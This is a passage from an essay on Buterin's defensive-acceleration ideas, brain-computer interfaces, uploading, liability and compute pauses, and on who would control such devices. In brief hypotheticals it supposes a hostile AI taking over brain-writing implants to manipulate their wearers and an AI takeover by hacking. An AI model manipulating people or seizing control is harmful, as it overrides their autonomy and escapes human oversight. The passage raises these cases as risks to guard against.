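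Buterin thought the case for legal liability was strongest for users, because they decide what an AI does. Users who have to pay for the damage have a reason to choose AI that extends human thinking and keeps responding to human intentions, rather than AI that acts for itself. In the worked example of the bird problem, a company works 21 times faster by removing the person, but with liability it would have to weigh that gain against the damages it might owe.

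Liability also avoids a weakness Buterin saw in California's SB-1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for models costing more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, soon trained a leading model for about $6 million, well below that threshold. But courts could not award damages after human extinction. Buterin admits that liability does not reach militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a superintelligent AI catastrophe and which governments usually exempt from safety rules.

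The stronger measure is to cut computing power for a year or two, which Buterin called a "soft pause", according to Block Media's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Suggests Temporary Global Computing Resource Restriction*. At METR's rate, AI time horizons grow about a hundredfold in two years, so a pause that stopped AI progress completely would hold back a great deal. BCIs advance much less in that time. Between 2024 and 2026 they became more accurate and easier to live with, but no faster, and they would have to improve far more than that to merge a mind with AI. A cut in computing power could also slow BCI research, since the devices rely on AI to decode brain signals. Buterin's pause might give people time to prepare for superintelligence in other ways, but merging would need a delay of decades.

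BCIs might help sooner with negotiating a longer delay. The commenter on *We have to Upgrade* suggests that American and Chinese leaders could use them to verify that each was telling the truth about a treaty on advanced AI. That would require a device that could detect a lie in someone who wants to hide it, whereas Harrell's implant decodes words he is trying to say.

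## Is a brain-computer interface a defensive technology, and who would control it?

Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) are an awkward fit for d/acc because a device that could detect when an unwilling person is lying would help a secret policeman interrogate a prisoner as much as it would help two governments trust a treaty.

Under Buterin's d/acc, a technology should favour defence and should not give central authorities more power. He believes uploading, the last stage of merging, favours defence extremely well. In the 2023 essay, he called it "the ultimate d/acc for physical security" because bodies are soft and hard to protect, while data is easy to copy.

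### Backups and patches

Buterin returned to the idea of backups when he discussed engineered diseases with 80,000 Hours. In his worst case, each infected person infects 18 others. He thought air filtering might cut this to nine or fewer, but at nine the disease would still spread very fast. An uploaded person could not catch it.

Wiblin had a more general worry, that machines may have a lasting advantage when they attack people. A defender can fix a weakness in a computer almost as soon as somebody finds it, but nobody can rewrite a human body that quickly. Buterin replied that the interface through which people reach the world needs to include machines that protect them. His example was Rabby, a cryptocurrency wallet that warns users before they send money to an unfamiliar address and shows them what a transaction would do. A BCI might protect its wearer against fraud in a similar way.

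Backups protect uploaded people from being destroyed but also make them easier to kidnap. Someone who stole a backup could run a copy of the person and question or punish it for as long as they liked, and the original might never find out.

Uploading therefore turns much of physical security into computer security, where Buterin is more optimistic. He expects AI to become so good at finding bugs that developers will be able to remove them all before releasing their code. That would keep out outside attackers, but it wouldn't protect an uploaded person from the company that runs the computer, which already has access.

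BCIs raise similar problems long before uploading. Anyone who obtained the output of Casey Harrell's speech implant would have a record of much of his private life. This is closer to bugging a phone than to reading a mind, but Buterin hopes later devices will work with something more like thought. Russian police, who already use facial recognition to find protesters, could use a good enough BCI to find people who had only considered protesting. A device that writes to the brain would also make manipulation harder to resist, because the wearer could not look away.

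Nielsen doubts that anyone can sort technologies neatly into offensive and defensive, because most have both uses. If a technology is offensive whenever one group can use it to kill another, then even a vaccine is offensive, because a group could withhold it. He finds it clearer to ask whose interest a use serves, though people who manipulate others often sincerely believe they are helping them. An implant that calmed a strong emotion could serve a patient who had asked for it, but could also make a dissident less angry with the government.

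Nielsen (2026) goes further in *Which Future?*, arguing that any deep enough understanding of reality can be used for good or ill. Researchers who can control a system well enough to improve it can usually make it worse by the same means. For BCIs, this suggests that a laboratory able to add a useful fact to someone's memory would be close to being able to add a false one. Nielsen also expects BCIs and uploads to speed up the race to develop powerful technologies, and he is unsure whether they increase or reduce the underlying danger.

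Whether a BCI favours defence depends on who decides what it reads and writes. Its fit with d/acc therefore depends mainly on the second of d/acc's conditions.

### The dangers Buterin concedes

Buterin accepts that BCIs are worrying because their effects may be irreversible, they may give powerful people a further advantage, and reading from and writing to people's minds is dangerous in itself. He responds that a security-focused open-source movement should take a leading role, instead of closed companies and venture capital funds. He also argues that all these problems would be worse with superintelligent AI that operates independently of people.

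The second answer is most convincing about irreversibility. A surgeon may be able to remove an implant that someone regrets, but people who lost control to a superintelligence would probably never get it back.

Buterin is less convincing about inequality. He points out that some people can use ChatGPT and others can't, so a divide between the enhanced and the unenhanced already exists. But opening a website is much easier than having brain surgery. Buterin also told 80,000 Hours that AI helps him most in areas where he is a beginner. If BCIs worked the same way, they might narrow the gaps among people who had them while widening the gap with everyone else. By Buterin's own argument from competition, people without implants would lose their say over the future and become the pets of merged humans instead of AIs.

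The answer fails for access to people's minds. An independent AI has to influence people through what they see and hear. If millions of people wore devices that could write to their brains, a hostile AI that took over those devices could influence them far more directly. Merging would remove this danger only if it replaced independent superintelligence. If BCIs arrive while companies are also building independent AIs, people will face both sets of risks.

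### Open code

Buterin told 80,000 Hours that closed code felt especially dangerous in "computer hardware reading your mind", and asked whether people would want Microsoft, Google or Huawei to upload them. If the code is open source, independent experts can look for hidden surveillance and warn everyone else, including people who can't read the code.

The industry has not developed as he hoped. Neuralink and Paradromics, two of the best-known implant companies, are private firms that rely on investors. Elon Musk, who co-founded Neuralink, also founded the AI company xAI, so one person has had a large stake in both the interface and the AI it could connect to.

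Buterin's hope that the BCI industry will become a political force adds to the difficulty. He imagined the billions of dollars behind it coming from venture capitalists and Middle Eastern countries, the sort of backers he did not want in the lead. Investors putting in that much will expect to own something valuable, and a design that anyone may copy is harder to profit from.

Ethereum, an open-source project whose currency was worth about $450 billion at the time of the interview, is a partial counterexample. But people can join Ethereum by downloading software, while an implant needs a factory, clinical trials and a surgeon. An open-source movement could write the implant's software without controlling any of these.

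Model size also limits what open source can offer. A person who runs an open AI model at home can keep their data private, adapt the model to their needs and be sure that nobody will withdraw or change it, but Buterin noted that these advantages apply only to models small enough for consumer hardware. A program that decodes speech might be small enough. Merging, however, would join a person to an AI that could keep up with superintelligence, and such an AI would more likely run in a company's data centre. The wearer could then depend on that company for most of their thinking, even if they could read all the code in the implant.

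Nielsen objects that control passes to the people who make the tools even when the code is open. He could in principle change his open-source web browser, but in practice he has to use what its makers give him, because very few people have the skill to change such a program and fewer still have the time and money. This matters more as technology shapes more of people's lives, and he fears that humans will end up as "techno-chattel to toolmakers, no matter how benevolent".

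Nielsen considers one reply to his own objection, that people could ask a superintelligent AI to rewrite their tools. He expects this to return some control, but not much, because saying exactly what you want is a difficult skill, as film directors know. Zhou's friend set a Pokémon speedrun record by prompting Claude, which shows that AI can now make up for a lot of missing expertise. But a speedrun has an obvious measure of success, and it is much harder to specify an implant that helps its wearer think without steering what they think. The wearer would also have to judge the new version with a mind already influenced by the old one, and the makers of the AI could influence how it rewrote the implant.

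The conduct of large technology companies is some evidence on the other side. Nielsen wonders why Apple, Google and Microsoft do not behave much worse than they do. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about East Germans, yet it behaves far better. The usual explanations are that Apple has no police force and that its customers can leave. Nielsen finds these largely unconvincing, because a company can do serious harm legally and it is very hard to live without all three companies. If nobody knows why they behave this well, it is hard to be confident that they would continue to do so once their devices were inside customers' heads.

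### Who pays for safety?

Even a well-meaning BCI company would have more reason to prevent some harms than others. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when accidents harm customers immediately and customers can see the cause. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly fiftyfold in fifty years, partly because crashes are bad for business. Markets do much worse when the harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, or affects people other than the customers, as with air pollution.

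Companies will work hard to avoid infections after surgery, as they do with plane crashes. Manipulation could be more like asbestos. If an implant slowly changed its wearer's opinions, the wearer might never notice, and if this happened to millions of voters, people without implants would also have to live under the government those voters elected. Companies also have a reason to let others pay for security research, because making an open design safer helps every rival that uses it.

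Buterin told 80,000 Hours that many basic protections against pandemics would require no coercion and perhaps $5 billion of government money at most, yet they were not happening. Some of the money for this work came from a windfall. In 2021 he unexpectedly received a huge quantity of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu and gave a large part of it to a Covid relief group in India. He expected the group to get perhaps $25 million for the coins, but it got $470 million. Part of this paid for Balvi, an effort to fund open-source work on airborne disease. The money was useful, but nobody can plan a programme around such unpredictable gifts.

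Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, created a programme for defensive technology after reading Buterin's essay. It takes an option to invest $250,000 in each new company. That should help with products that somebody will buy, but not with much of what worries Nielsen. He thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if the makers of the Covid vaccines had earned ten times as much, and he suggests a tax on AI to reflect the harm it does. Legal liability, which Buterin later supported, would also make somebody pay for the damage. But it would work poorly for a BCI that changed people's opinions, because a court would need to know what the wearer would otherwise have believed.

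### When one discovery is enough

Two objections to d/acc would remain even if open-source developers built every BCI and did it well.

The computer scientist Wei Dai argues that AI may favour attack. As Wiblin summarised the argument for 80,000 Hours, AI will probably speed up research in many directions at once, and a single discovery that strongly favoured attackers could destabilise the world or kill everyone. The overall risk could therefore be high even if each field looks fairly safe. To use invented numbers, if AI opened up 20 new fields and each had an independent 5% chance of producing such a discovery, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

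Buterin replied that an attacker's advantage in one field is not a disaster by itself, because strong defences in other fields can compensate. Cannons made castles obsolete, yet he doubts that war as a whole favours attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. He was more worried about the transition, when rapid advances upset old assumptions and tempt people to risk an attack. He also argued that defensive work can prevent whole classes of disaster. Good enough cybersecurity, for example, would rule out an AI takeover by hacking.

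The reply works for discoveries that leave survivors. Countries that lost their castles could still build other defences, but nobody would be left to do so after a weapon killed everyone. Backups kept beyond the weapon's reach might help, but they would protect only people who had uploaded. Buterin allowed that it might become clear over the following decade that some fields had to slow down.

Nielsen similarly worries about "recipes for ruin", his term for catastrophic technologies that are easy to make once somebody knows how. Societies usually control dangerous technology by noticing the harm and responding, as they did with the ozone layer. A recipe for ruin might leave no time to respond, so Nielsen thinks the only sensible policy would be to avoid discovering it. He finds d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist, but if they do, he calls it a good start that leaves out the main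 long-run problem.

Nobody knows whether cheap methods of ending civilisation exist. Nielsen cites the 1954 nuclear test Castle Bravo, which its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had assumed was inert took part in the reaction. The test shows that excellent scientists can miss a deadly possibility, though a bomb two and a half times as powerful as planned is far from a cheap way to end civilisation. Nielsen acknowledges that people's intuitions about this depend heavily on their backgrounds.

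Merging could make the problem worse. People with enhanced minds would explore new technologies faster, and spreading that ability widely, as d/acc recommends, would put any recipe within reach of more people. Governments would then have a strong motive to monitor people's thoughts, and BCIs would let them do it. Nielsen notes that surveillance has helped make aviation and nuclear technology safer, but that it gives the watchers power over the people they watch. He hopes that cryptography can limit this power. For instance, a company could screen orders for dangerous DNA while the orders stay encrypted, though no one yet knows how to screen thoughts this way.

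### "We are the good guys"

Buterin's latest argument about who should hold dangerous technology, *Contra Scott on SURA* (28 November 2026), opposes plan C, the proposal that careful AI companies should race ahead. It uses one of Scott Alexander's older ideas against him. Alexander had praised logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Violence works equally well for both. Buterin thinks racing ahead is more like violence, because anyone who feels sure of their own goodness can use the same justification.

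According to EconoTimes's summary of Buterin's case, for the plan to work, it must also be possible to align a powerful system and to separate its capabilities from its safety, and the leading company must keep control under great pressure.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) includes Alexander's reply. If governments cannot agree on the global pause he supports, he wants the most careful companies to agree on one among themselves. If that fails too, he sees no reason for the better side to surrender, just as he would not ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. Pace instead compares the companies to two militias planning a coup, one of which only wants to act before the other, and argues that a government that discovers them should arrest both. Pace's analogy fits better in one respect, because the careful companies are helping to build the thing they fear, whereas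 Ukraine did not start its war. But Pace assumes a government able to stop both sides, and Alexander is arguing about what to do without one.

Buterin lists the six parts of his argument near the start of the essay, and merging is not one of them, but his objection to trusting self-appointed good guys would also apply to a company that asked for access to people's minds. EconoTimes reports that he suggests dividing an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, between several jurisdictions so that no organisation holds the complete set. People could divide the backup of an uploaded mind in the same way, which would make it harder to steal. But a computer would need all the pieces to run the mind, and whoever controlled that computer would control the person.
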